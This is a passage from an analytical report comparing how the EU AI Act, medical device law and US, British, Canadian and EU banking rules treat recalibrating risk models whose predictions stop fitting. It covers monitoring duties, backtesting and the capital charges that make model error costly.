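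The original provider stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider. Under the 2026 amendment, this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The amendment also makes failure to cooperate punishable by a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Providers can opt out by specifying that nobody may turn their system into a high-risk one, but that does not seem to help the maker of a device that was high-risk from the start. Original providers can still protect trade secrets, which might include the model's weights. A hospital can recalibrate displayed probabilities without the weights but would need them to refit the model.

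| Who acts, and how | Probable result | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The maker applies a correction it planned at the initial assessment | No new assessment | Whether the exemption covers systems that do not learn |
| The maker applies an unplanned correction | New assessment if the change affects compliance | Whether better calibration with lower sensitivity counts |
| The hospital changes the displayed risks | The hospital becomes the provider if the modification is substantial | The same question about compliance |
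| The hospital only changes the displayed risk at which doctors act | No change to the system | Whether this follows the instructions for use |

A maker could use the instructions to remove much of the uncertainty. Article 13 already requires them to cover maintenance measures and their frequency. The maker could include a yearly comparison of predicted and actual cases, with a formula and limits for adjusting the intercept. If the initial assessment also covered this procedure, a hospital that followed it would be carrying out planned maintenance, which is hard to describe as an unforeseen modification. The maker would have to show in advance that the procedure was safe across a range of prevalences.

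A provider that lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the high-risk duties start can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A recital to the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent to a substantial modification. But these older systems never had an initial assessment under the AI Act in which the provider could have planned a correction. If recalibration counted as a significant change, the provider would have to bring the whole system into compliance to fix its probabilities, and some providers would probably leave them uncorrected. The exemption ends in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals.

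### Why medical devices are under two laws

For products covered by a law listed in Section A of Annex I, the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply alongside that law. For products covered by a law in Section B, almost none of the Act applies directly, and the EU writes similar requirements into the product law instead. The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B but left medical devices in Section A.

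The European Parliament and Council justified the move by citing the overlap between the two laws and the specific nature of the machinery sector. They gave no separate reason for keeping medical devices where they were. In general, they hold that the AI Act complements product law without duplicating it, because it deals with risks particular to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. As a more limited remedy where the laws do overlap, they required the Commission to identify, by August 2027, AI Act requirements that it can limit because a product law in Section A gives equal or better protection.

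These limits can affect the articles on accuracy, disclosure and data, but not the monitoring duties in Articles 26 and 72. Hospitals would therefore still have to monitor high-risk devices even if the Commission decided that device law already covered all of the maker's disclosure duties.

In the meantime, manufacturers can combine much of the work. MDCG 2025-6, non-binding joint guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and its AI Board, explains that a manufacturer can keep one set of technical documentation and one quality management system for both laws, and add the AI Act's monitoring to its existing surveillance plan. The notified body that assesses the device also checks the AI Act's requirements in the same assessment. Under the 2026 amendment, notified bodies designated under device law may do this for now, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by January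 2028.

Device law and the AI Act set different tests for changes, which the guidance cannot merge. Under device law, a hospital that modifies a device takes on the manufacturer's obligations if compliance "may be affected". The AI Act defines a substantial modification partly by whether compliance "is affected". A recalibration could in principle meet one test but not the other.

### The dispute over double regulation

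Device makers, represented by MedTech Europe, want the AI Act's requirements to apply to them only through device law. They argue that the Medical Device Regulation already requires clinical evidence, risk management, outside assessment and surveillance. In their view, a second law means more documents, two sets of definitions and more work for notified bodies, which could delay useful devices and burden small companies most. Lawmakers give this argument some support in the amendment, where they accept that the AI Act has been more burdensome than expected and ask for standards that would reduce duplicate testing, documentation and reporting.

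In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B as part of a wider revision of device law, which is still pending. The Commission would then bring AI requirements into device law through later acts.

The opposing argument is that device law was not written for AI. It does not require that training data reflect the setting where a hospital will use the device, or that instructions list the circumstances that alter accuracy. Only device law's general rules would protect patients until the later acts were in force, and their protection after that would depend on what the Commission included in those acts.

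The Commission must add requirements to machinery law that reflect the AI Act's rules on accuracy, disclosure, data, quality management, logs, provider monitoring and incident reports. That list does not include the deployer's duty to monitor. If medical devices followed the same route, hospitals could lose the only general duty that makes them check how a device performs on their own patients.

The AI Act and device law often require the same information in different forms, so industry's case is stronger on paperwork than on hospitals' duties, which device law does not duplicate. Lawmakers could move the requirements for manufacturers into device law and keep Article 26 of the AI Act for hospitals. Neither law mentions calibration, so moving devices from one law to the other would not by itself make their probabilities more reliable.

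### How banks can comply through financial law

The Act has a lighter monitoring requirement for banks, because they already have to follow detailed rules on internal governance. A bank that buys a high-risk credit model is a deployer, and under Article 26 it is considered to meet the duty to monitor the model if it complies with the governance rules in EU financial services law. This provision covers only monitoring, so the bank apparently still has to suspend a model that presents a risk and report serious incidents.

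A bank that builds its own model is also a provider and has more duties. Complying with financial law fulfils most of its Article 17 duty to run a quality management system, but not the parts on risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting. The bank can build the monitoring required by Article 72 into its existing systems only if they give an equivalent level of protection. If it already reports incidents under equivalent EU rules, the AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

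Changing a credit model is also easier than changing a medical device. Providers of credit models assess their own conformity, without a notified body. A bank that recalibrates its own model would decide for itself whether the modification was substantial and, if so, carry out the new assessment. Its financial supervisor, which normally enforces the AI Act for such models, could later disagree.

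## What do bank supervisors expect when a model stops fitting?

Supervisors in the United States, Britain and Canada expect banks to compare a model's predictions with later outcomes, and to consider recalibrating a model that is persistently wrong. Most of these expectations are guidance. American supervisors softened theirs in April 2026, when they told banks that departing from the guidance would not in itself lead to criticism.

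The American approach goes back to *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, joined them in issuing the replacement, SR 26-2. Models that determine how much capital a bank must hold also have their own binding rules.

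### How banks manage model risk

A bank usually starts with an inventory of its models and the information it needs to judge their risks. It then decides how much scrutiny each model needs, which under SR 26-2 depends on the model's materiality. Materiality combines a model's purpose with its exposure, or how much of the bank's business relies on its output. A model that sets credit limits for every card customer would be highly material. A model that forecasts demand for cash at a few branches probably would not be, so the bank might only record it, monitor it and check whether it becomes more important.

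Both American texts rely on "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get it changed. A bank needs these reviewers because a model's users may benefit from its mistakes. For example, a model that underestimates defaults lets a lending department approve more loans. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that users are less likely to question a result that benefits them.

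Reviewers validate a model by examining its design and data, monitoring it in use and carrying out outcomes analysis, which compares its outputs with what later happened. Backtesting is outcomes analysis on a period whose data the developers didn't use. Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of defaulting within a year, so the bank expects 200 defaults. If borrowers defaulted independently, the number would fall between about 173 and 227 in 95% of years. A bank that saw 300 defaults would need to find out why. But a recession hits many borrowers at once, so the realistic range is wider, and 300 defaults could result from a flawed model or from a downturn.

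The 2011 guidance distinguished tests of ranking from tests of absolute accuracy and advised banks to use several kinds of test. A bank that followed this advice would check calibration as well as ranking, at least for a model whose probabilities it used directly. SR 26-2 omits the distinction and calls only for checking whether outcomes match the model's objectives and business use.

A bank must wait a year to properly backtest a model that predicts defaults within one year, and much longer for a model that predicts losses over the life of a mortgage. In 2011, the agencies recommended that banks use early-warning measures while they wait. For a loan model, one such measure could be the share of new borrowers who miss their first payment.

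### What changed in April 2026

SR 26-2 keeps this basic approach but is shorter and less demanding.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All banks that the two agencies supervised, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Inventory | Banks "should maintain" one | "Common industry practice" |
| Regular review | At least once a year for each model | Depends on the model, its purpose and the data |
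| Outcomes persistently outside the bank's limits | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "is warranted" | The same steps "may be warranted" |
| Checks on a recalibrated model | Independent review, and a comparison of the old and new versions with outcomes | Effective challenge in general |
| Uncertainty in outputs | Confidence intervals, ranges and conservative adjustments | General advice to understand and communicate limitations |

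SR 26-2 still applies to smaller banks that have significant exposure to model risk. The practical change may be modest for most smaller banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a 2025 clarification that the old guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year. The OCC has also withdrawn its examiners' handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

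The change from "is warranted" to "may be warranted" is statistically defensible, since a model can miss its targets for temporary reasons, as credit models did during the pandemic relief of 2020. The old wording was also less strict than it looks, because each bank set its own limits and could make them wide.

The agencies' reason for dropping the specific checks on recalibration is less clear. In 2011, they wanted an independent party to review any recalibration and banks to test the adjusted model alongside the original. If the adjusted model did no better, the bank was to look for further changes before replacing the original. This comparison helps guard against recalibrating to noise.

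### What happened to uncertainty

In their 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC noted that a bank can sometimes measure the uncertainty of a model's outputs, for example with a confidence interval around a statistical model's estimate, and at other times can only describe it. They suggested that reports give decision-makers a range of results. A bank's directors might then see a loss forecast of "$80 million to $140 million" instead of "$100 million".

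The agencies also thought it could be prudent to adjust uncertain estimates in a conservative direction. For instance, a bank unsure of a 2% default estimate might use 2.5%. This deliberately makes the model's probabilities less accurate. The higher estimate protects the bank when it sets money aside for losses, but if the bank also uses it to price loans, it will charge many customers too much.

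The agencies listed other problems with conservatism. An assumption that is cautious today may not stay cautious. Picking an extreme value from a distribution gives no protection if the bank estimated the distribution badly. A safety margin can also become an excuse for not improving the model. The agencies therefore wanted banks to define and measure how conservative their adjustments were.

Very little of this survives in SR 26-2, the guidance from the Federal Reserve and its partners. SR 26-2 mentions uncertainty only to warn that using a model beyond its intended purpose increases it. It advises users to supplement a model's output with other information, and it still accepts overlays, which are a bank's adjustments to that output. But it does not mention confidence intervals, ranges of output or conservative adjustment, so a risk manager who wants the directors to see a range can no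 longer cite current American model-risk guidance that recommends one.

### What American supervisors can still enforce

The promise not to criticise banks is only partly new, because SR 11-7 was also guidance and SR 26-2 cites existing rules on how the agencies use guidance. The agencies' power to act comes from statute. Section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act lets regulators order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound practice" and, in some circumstances, fine it or end its deposit insurance.

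The Act does not define "unsafe or unsound practice". Some courts have used a 1966 description that covers imprudent conduct whose possible consequences include abnormal risk or loss. The OCC and FDIC adopted a narrower definition in August 2026, which took effect on 2 November. According to the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a practice must be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have already materially harmed the bank's finances or, if continued, be likely to materially harm them or create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

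Suppose a bank earns $500 million a year and does nothing about a model that predicts 2% defaults when the true figure is 4%. If the model covers $1 billion of card lending, the unexpected defaults come to $20 million before any recoveries, or 4% of annual profit, and supervisors would struggle to call that material harm. If it covers $20 billion of business loans, the same error means $400 million of unexpected defaults, or 80% of annual profit, and supervisors would have a much stronger case for material harm.

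Examiners can also issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that they expect the bank to address. Under the new rule, they can issue one for imprudent conduct only if the conduct has caused material financial harm or could reasonably be expected to, which is a lower standard than "likely". They can also issue one for a violation of banking law. For lesser weaknesses, they can make a "supervisory observation", and the bank decides whether to act on it.

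All of these tests for imprudent conduct concern harm to the bank or the insurance fund. If a model overestimates default risk for some group of customers, the bank might lose only a little business while refusing loans to creditworthy people. Supervisors would then have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination in lending.

SR 26-2 may still have some indirect legal weight. It describes what three agencies regard as sound practice, which could help show the generally accepted standards of prudent operation. But never backtesting an important model would not meet the definition by itself, because supervisors would also have to show actual or likely harm.

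### When a bank extends a model to new clients

Errors are especially likely when a bank applies a model to people unlike those on whom it was built, and ordinary backtesting may miss them. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 19,000 salaried borrowers will default, and 2% do. The bank then also uses it for 1,000 self-employed borrowers. The model predicts an average risk of 2% for them too, but 5% default. Across all 20,000 borrowers, the bank expected 400 defaults and sees 430. Even if defaults were independent, the normal range would be about 361 to 439, so the model passes. Testing the self-employed borrowers separately would have exposed the problem, because the bank expected 20 defaults among them and saw 50.

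Under the 2011 guidance, banks were to verify that any extension of a model beyond its original scope was valid. If they lacked the data to validate a model for its new use, they were to tell users and senior managers and limit the risk in other ways. SR 26-2 describes sound practice as "considering additional analysis" of the new use and reviewing existing controls. A careful bank would read that as a reason to test the new clients separately, but the wording also allows a bank to consider further analysis and decide against it.

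A bank also has less evidence about new clients than you might think from the figures. It learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it cannot directly check the model's predictions for applicants it rejected. If the model wrongly rates many self-employed applicants as high-risk, the bank will turn them away and never see the error in its records.

### When a bank buys a model

Many banks buy models from vendors, who may keep the code, data and methods secret. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to require evidence of how the vendor had developed and tested the model, and to investigate whether the development data was representative of their own customers. The regulators expected banks to monitor the model using their own outcomes and to have a plan in case the vendor withdrew it. They also told banks to expect vendors to monitor the model's performance, disclose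 the results and update the model.

SR 26-2 still calls for banks to validate and monitor vendor models, analyze their outcomes, and understand their design and development data. It allows for the fact that a bank may not receive all the information it would have for its own model. It no longer includes the expectations about vendors' own monitoring or the contingency plan.

A vendor's secrecy hinders recalibration less than validation, because to recalibrate a model a bank needs only the vendor's predicted probabilities and its own record of defaults. SR 26-2 says that outcomes analysis can support recalibration. Unlike a hospital in the EU, an American bank does not risk taking on the legal duties of the model's maker by recalibrating it. However, a bank that cannot examine the model may struggle to work out why it went wrong.

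### Britain's firmer expectations

British supervisors have kept much of what American supervisors removed. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied its *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) since May 2024. SS1/23 covers banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, and it applies to all the models those banks use for business decisions. Its expectations are not themselves rules.

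SS1/23 is more specific about what should happen when a model stops fitting. A bank's board should set its tolerance for errors. The bank should then set written thresholds for acceptable performance and criteria for deciding whether a breach calls for recalibration or redevelopment. It should also have a process for finding the root cause, which partly answers the objection that analysts recalibrate before they know why a model is inaccurate. A senior manager is accountable for the whole framework.

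Using an important model after a persistent breach or outside its intended purpose counts as an exception. The PRA expects banks to define in advance which exceptions they would allow and how staff should escalate them. In the example of the self-employed borrowers, a bank that had approved the model only for salaried people would have to treat this use as temporary, adjust its output and report the matter to senior managers.

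SS1/23 also retains model uncertainty, which it defines as the uncertainty in a model's parameters and results. Banks should show that they understand and manage this uncertainty, and justify any conservative adjustment. When they adjust a model's output, they should report the result with and without the adjustment so decision-makers can see how much of the figure comes from judgement.

The two countries moved in opposite directions. On 16 April 2026, the PRA began expecting banks with approved capital models to assess their stress-testing models against SS1/23, according to the PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026). Stress tests estimate a bank's losses in a severe downturn. The American agencies issued SR 26-2 the next day.

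### Models that recalibrate themselves

Some models recalculate their own parameters as new data arrive. This can keep them accurate, but small changes can add up, as they can with repeated updates to a medical device. Suppose a bank reviews any update that changes borrowers' estimated odds of default by more than 5%, and a model's monthly updates each raise those odds by 2%. No single update triggers a review, but after two years the estimated odds have risen by 61%, and a borrower whose estimated probability of default was 2% is now at about 3.2%.

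SS1/23 treats material changes over a period as changes that need testing. The bank should compare the model's outputs from before and after with actual outcomes. *PS6/23* (2023), the PRA's response to comments on the draft, reports that some banks objected that rerunning tests automatically would take too much computing power, particularly for trading models. The PRA merged its separate provision on such models into the general one on model changes, but still expects banks to control the accumulated effect of changes.

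When the PRA met 21 firms in October 2025, banks had not fully worked out how to handle a model that stops fitting. The PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), the slides for those meetings, reports that firms' policies generally tied the frequency of monitoring to a model's importance but set no numerical limits. Supervisors thought that checks every six months might be too infrequent for a model that recalibrates itself. They also suggested that banks approve a fallback model in advance, in case performance deteriorates too fast to repair, and have a way to switch the model off in extreme cases.

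More frequent checks help most when outcomes arrive quickly, as they do in trading. Weekly checks of a one-year default model can show that the applicants have changed or that the model's parameters have moved a long way, but they won't show any sooner whether this month's borrowers will repay. Either change could justify pausing the updates until the bank has outcomes to test them against.

### Canada's approach

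Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has published its final *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers banks, insurers and trust companies, and applies to AI models of all kinds in proportion to their risk. Under the guideline, institutions should define thresholds for poor performance and have plans for a model that deteriorates or fails.

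Under E-23, people independent of a model's developers should review it when it breaches those thresholds or its parameters change. A recalibration would therefore normally lead to a review, although the bank can match the depth of the review to the model's risk. A bank can keep using a model with known weaknesses if it has measures to compensate for them or can justify the decision.

Institutions asked OSFI how to get approval for changes to a model that is always changing. OSFI replied that they should set their own criteria for when a self-learning model has materially changed. This is practical, but the protection then depends on the criteria they choose. A bank that looked only at the size of each update would miss the gradual 61% rise in the example above.

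### The case for lighter guidance

Supporters of lighter supervision argue that banks and examiners have spent too much time on paperwork. A detailed checklist can lead a bank to document a trivial model as thoroughly as one used for half its lending. Tailored guidance lets the bank focus on the models that could do serious damage. *Bank Supervision*, an analysis by the think tank American Action Forum, makes a related case for the August rule, predicting that it will reduce the burden of non-binding but influential findings.

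One commenter quoted in the Federal Register (2026) also raised accountability, arguing that heavy use of examiners' findings had moved decisions from public rulemaking into private supervision of individual banks. If supervisors want every bank to backtest its models, they can propose a rule and let the public comment on it.

Caution can also delay better models. Participants in the Bank of England's (2026) AI roundtables said that wary risk departments might be slowing the introduction of AI, partly because these departments wanted to show that they had met supervisors' expectations. But participants disagreed about whether risk departments were too cautious, and a shortage of AI skills was another possible cause of the delay.

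Banks also have a stronger self-interest in monitoring their models than device makers do, because a bank that underestimates defaults loses its own money. A device maker may never learn that its product is miscalibrated at one hospital.

### The case that it weakens monitoring

A bank has the least incentive to correct a model when the errors make its results look better. A model that underestimates risk raises lending and reported profits at first, and the losses come later, possibly after the people responsible have collected their bonuses. The 2011 guidance noted that estimates of risk can become too optimistic in good times, when validation is most useful but probably seems least urgent. Deposit insurance also means that others may bear part of the loss if the bank fails.

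Opponents of the August rule argued that weak policies and procedures can be a sign of financial trouble before it appears in the accounts. The OCC and FDIC replied that the opponents had not demonstrated this link and that the claim did not match the agencies' experience. The agencies cited the 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank and other banks as a reason to concentrate on material financial risks.

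For models, however, the link is fairly direct. Without outcomes analysis, the bank and its examiners may not know that a model predicts only half the defaults that occur. Examiners now generally need grounds to expect material harm before they can demand a correction, and the missing analysis would often have supplied those grounds. Examiners can compare a bank's forecasts with its losses themselves, but losses on long-term loans may come too late for the comparison to help.

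There is no good evidence yet on how banks have responded to SR 26-2, which is less than eight months old. Large banks already have validation teams and are unlikely to dismiss them at once. If validation weakens, the first signs would probably be longer gaps between reviews or recalibrations without an independent check. The PRA found that British banks had set few numerical limits more than a year after SS1/23 took effect, which suggests that firmer guidance does not guarantee precise monitoring.

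The American agencies could have relaxed the rules for minor models and still reserved the right to criticise a large bank that never compares an important model's predictions with outcomes. A bank that already records who repays can make this comparison at little cost, so the argument about needless paperwork hardly applies.

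## Where do financial rules attach a cost to model error?

Capital is funding that can absorb losses, mostly shareholders' money, and it usually costs a bank more than borrowing. Bank capital rules attach this cost to model error in two ways. A bank that measures trading risk with its own model needs more capital if its losses exceed the model's forecasts too often. A European bank that estimates its borrowers' chances of default must add a margin for error to the estimates, which raises the capital it needs. Supervisory guidance on model risk does not automatically increase required capital.

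The two charges apply at different times because outcomes arrive at different speeds. A trading model can be tested against about 250 daily results a year, so regulators can charge for errors after they happen. A model that predicts default within one year can be tested against only one new default rate a year, so regulators charge for uncertainty in advance.

### Counting the days when losses exceed the forecast

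Value-at-risk (VaR) is a forecast of how much a bank could lose. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is $10 million, it should lose more than $10 million on only 1% of trading days. Backtesting VaR therefore checks calibration at a single probability.

The Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree on international standards, set out the test in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The Committee's standards bind banks once countries write them into law. The EU has delayed the newest market-risk rules, so some EU banks still use the older kind of model.

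The Basel Committee's current *Internal models approach* requires a bank to compare each day's value at risk (VaR) with its actual profit or loss, and with the profit or loss it would have made by holding the previous evening's positions unchanged. The second figure removes the effect of trading during the day. A loss larger than VaR is an exception. The bank counts exceptions separately for the two results and uses the higher count. A day with missing figures also counts as an exception, so missing data can't improve a bank's record.

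Over 250 days, an accurate model produces 2.5 exceptions on average. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions is:

(number of ways to pick *k* days out of 250) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 − *k*)

This gives an 8.1% chance of no exceptions, a 10.8% chance of five or more and a 0.03% chance of ten or more. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* derives three zones from these figures. The amber zone (yellow in older versions) starts at five exceptions, the lowest count for which an accurate model would produce that many or fewer at least 95% of the time. The red zone starts at ten, the lowest count that meets the same test at 99.99%.

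The zone determines a multiplier. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a companion chapter on capital requirements, applies it to the bank's average modelled risk over the previous 60 days. The last column assumes that this average is $200 million.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | $300 million |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | $340 million |
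| 6 | Amber | 1.76 | $352 million |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | $366 million |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 | $376 million |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | $384 million |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | $400 million |

The fifth exception is the most expensive. If capital costs the bank 10 cents per dollar a year more than borrowing, holding an extra $40 million of capital costs it an additional $4 million a year. In the red zone, the supervisor automatically raises the multiplier or may stop the bank from using the model.

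The multiplier amounts to a rough recalibration imposed from outside. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that VaR covers 98% of days instead of 99%. If daily results followed a bell curve, the bank would have to raise its VaR by about 13% to get back to 99%, and 1.70 is about 13% more than 1.50. The same calculation for ten exceptions gives almost exactly 2.00. Trading losses tend to have fat tails, meaning extreme losses are more common than a bell curve implies. The Basel Committee lists fat tails as an important factor in its choice of increments, but the increments are so close to the bell-curve values that they include little allowance for fat tails.

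Individual trading desks face a harsher penalty. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, must calculate its capital with the regulators' standard formula. Each desk must also show that its risk model's daily gains and losses resemble those from the bank's own pricing systems. One measure compares how the two series rank the days, and another compares their distributions. A model that showed half the true gain or loss every day would score perfectly on the first measure and fail the second. Similarly, a medical model can rank patients well but give them the wrong probabilities.

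### What the count misses

A year of data often cannot separate a good model from a mediocre one. These are the chances of landing in each zone, from the Basel Committee's table of probabilities:

| Share of days VaR really covers | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89% | 11% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 97% | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19% | 80.5% |

An accurate model enters the amber zone about one year in nine, and a model that produces exceptions at twice the intended rate incurs no penalty 44% of the time. The Basel Committee therefore rejected a single pass mark, and it wants supervisors to hear a bank's explanation before acting on an amber result.

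These probabilities also assume that exceptions are independent, but volatile days tend to cluster. Suppose a model overstates risk on 200 calm days, when losses exceed VaR 0.25% of the time, and understates risk on 50 turbulent days, when losses exceed VaR 4% of the time. The expected total is still 2.5 exceptions, and the model would stay in the green zone about nine years in ten. Yet on turbulent days, when the bank most needs a reliable forecast, exceptions would be four times as frequent as they should be. A supervisor could spot this from the dates of the exceptions, which don't affect the multiplier.

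The multiplier also does not depend on the size of each excess loss. If VaR is $10 million, a loss of $10.1 million and a loss of $500 million each count as one exception. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, does reflect the size of large losses, and it determines most of a bank's capital. Banks calculate it for a period of market stress, but backtesting checks VaR under recent conditions, so a bank can pass the test with a poor estimate of expected shortfall.

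Backtesting needs enough outcomes. When banks model the risk that companies whose bonds or shares they trade will default, they must estimate a loss that should be exceeded in only one year in 1,000. The Basel Committee accepts that nobody can properly backtest this estimate and relies on stress tests and other indirect checks.

### Calibrating to good and bad years

For ordinary loans, the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires banks with permission to use their own credit models to base each default probability on the long-run average of one-year default rates. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, explains how it applies this binding rule in a guide to internal models. The ECB (2026) updated the guide in June. In a statement the same day, the ECB (2026) stressed that its guidance is not binding. But banks need its permission to use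 these models, so they have good reason to follow the guidance.

A bank sorts its borrowers into grades by risk. For each past year, it divides the number of borrowers who defaulted by the number who were not in default when the year began, then averages the results over a period with a representative mix of good and bad years. The period should include at least the latest five years. Any earlier years must be consecutive with them, so a bank can't leave out a recession in the middle. Where default rates follow the economy, the share of bad years should be at least as high as over the past 20 years.

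Suppose 1% of borrowers default in a good year and 4% in a bad one. A bank has ten years of data with only one bad year, so its average default rate is 1.3%. If six of the past 20 years were bad, the average should be 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 4%, or 1.9%, and the ECB would expect the bank to raise its estimate.

A bank that bases its default estimates on a long-run average will look miscalibrated in most individual years. For example, it might predict a 1.9% default rate in a good year and see 1%, but cutting the estimate would leave it short of capital in the next recession. The ECB therefore wants banks to compare their estimates with both the yearly default rates and the long-run average. It also expects them to calculate a second average for 2008 to 2018, a period that begins with the financial crisis, and to justify or revise any estimate based on a figure below that average.

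The data must also represent the bank's current borrowers. A bank that adds data from other lenders to its own records should compare the default rates in the two sets. A material difference that it cannot explain suggests that the outside data do not represent its borrowers.

For the ECB, passing a statistical test on a small sample does not by itself show that a model's error is immaterial. Suppose a model predicts a long-run default rate of 2% for a group of 300 borrowers, and nine default instead of the expected six. If the model were accurate, nine or more would default about 15% of the time, so a standard test would not reject it. The ECB also looks for small errors in the same direction. If several neighbouring grades each have slightly more defaults than predicted, the bank should treat the error as systematic, even if no single grade fails a test.

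### What thin data cost

After making its best estimate, a bank adds a margin of conservatism to reflect the expected range of estimation error. The margin should be larger if the bank is missing more years of data or has made larger adjustments to compensate.

For illustration, take two banks that have each observed a default rate of 2%, one from 10,000 borrowers and the other from 500. If defaults are independent, the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an observed rate from the true one, is:

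standard error = √(default rate × (1 − default rate) ÷ number of borrowers)

Suppose each bank sets its margin at one standard error. The last row applies the EU's capital formula for home loans to €1 billion of lending and assumes the bank loses 20% of the value of each defaulted loan.

| | Larger bank | Smaller bank |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers observed for one year | 10,000 | 500 |
| Defaults | 200 | 10 |
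| Best estimate | 2% | 2% |
| Margin | 0.14 points | 0.63 points |
| Default probability used for capital | 2.14% | 2.63% |
| Capital required | about €33 million | about €37 million |

With no margin, both banks would need about €31 million. With the margin, the smaller bank needs more because it has less data, although its borrowers may be just as safe. This gives it an incentive to collect better data, an incentive that hospitals and device makers mostly lack. But defaults cluster in recessions, so data from a single good year, even on 10,000 borrowers, are little help in predicting defaults in the next downturn. The number of years observed matters as well as the number of borrowers.

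Adding a margin deliberately makes a probability less accurate, which was one of the objections to conservatism in the old American guidance. The ECB limits the harm by having banks test their estimates before adding the margin, so a bank can't use a large margin to make up for a best estimate that is too low.

### Machine learning in capital models

The ECB (2025) clarified its expectations for machine learning when it revised the guide in July 2025. It uses the term for models that have many parameters, can capture highly non-linear patterns and are hard to explain, which excludes logistic regression. The ECB expects banks to avoid needless complexity and to weigh any gain in performance against the added complexity.

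The ECB warns of a bias in calibration. Banks often use the same data to train a model that ranks borrowers and to measure the default rate in each grade. A flexible model can partly memorise its training data, placing borrowers who happened to default in the risky grades and those who happened to repay in the safe ones. The measured default rates are then too low for safe grades and too high for risky ones, because the model will separate new borrowers less accurately. The ECB wants banks to assess this bias and to measure how well a model generalises to data they did not use to train it.

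If a model updates itself, the ECB expects the bank to prevent automatic material changes and to detect when a series of small updates adds up to a material change. A significant change in how the model ranks borrowers is material. Banks must validate all capital models at least once a year, and may need to run some checks on machine-learning models more often.

Repairing a model can be slow if a bank has to wait for approval of a material change while running the old and new versions side by side. The ECB announced that, from 1 October 2026, it would let banks introduce material changes to credit models shortly after submitting a complete application, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB streamlines how it supervises banks' internal models* (2026). The bank's own control staff would first have to confirm that the new version complied with the rules. The new process should make it easier to correct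 a model that no longer fits, but a bank could start using a faulty change before the ECB had reviewed it.

### Do the charges reward accuracy?

The Basel Committee calls the multiplier a "built-in positive incentive" to keep a model's predictions good, but offers no data on how banks respond to it. The committee's figures allow a rough calculation of what a bank would gain or lose by misstating its risk. The calculation assumes that daily results are normally distributed, that VaR and the capital measure are wrong by the same proportion, and that the supervisor does nothing except apply the multiplier.

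| Modelled risk, compared with the true figure | Average multiplier | Average capital, compared with an accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% too high | 1.50 | 8% more |
| Accurate | 1.53 | The same |
| 12% too low | 1.66 | 4% less |
| 19% too low | 1.82 | 4% less |
| 29% too low | 1.97 | 9% less |

On these assumptions, a bank loses more than it gains by overstating its risk. Overstatement raises its capital requirement every day but avoids little in penalties, because an accurate model's average multiplier is already only slightly above the minimum. Understating risk does save capital, because a modest understatement often incurs no penalty and the multiplier stops rising at 2.00 however bad the model is.

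The multiplier alone is therefore too weak to make honest forecasting the cheapest policy. Much of the deterrent has to come from the supervisor's power to withdraw the model and from the duty to document and explain every exception. Those same consequences could lead a cautious bank to pad its forecasts, if it would rather hold extra capital than answer questions. Padding can show up as a long run without exceptions. An accurate model has only an 8.1% chance of a year without exceptions, and if the days were independent, the chance of five such years in a row would be about 1 in 285,000. A bank with that record would still receive the lowest multiplier.

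The main way a bank could game a credit model is through its choice of data. Leaving out a bad year or finding a favourable outside dataset can lower its risk estimates, and therefore the capital it must hold. Several rules seem designed to prevent this, including a requirement to use data from consecutive years and a ban on splitting a material change into smaller ones that need less scrutiny. The Basel Committee also requires banks to rank their sources of default estimates for traded assets in advance, expressly to stop cherry-picking. These rules show that regulators expect some banks to game their models, but they don't show how many do.

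## How would each regime handle the same change of population?

Suppose people start using a risk model in a population where the outcome is a tenth as common as in the population it was developed on. A bank using its own model is best placed to find and correct the resulting error, and an American hospital is worst placed. The main reason is that the bank records the outcomes and is allowed to change the model, while the hospital usually can't change its device.

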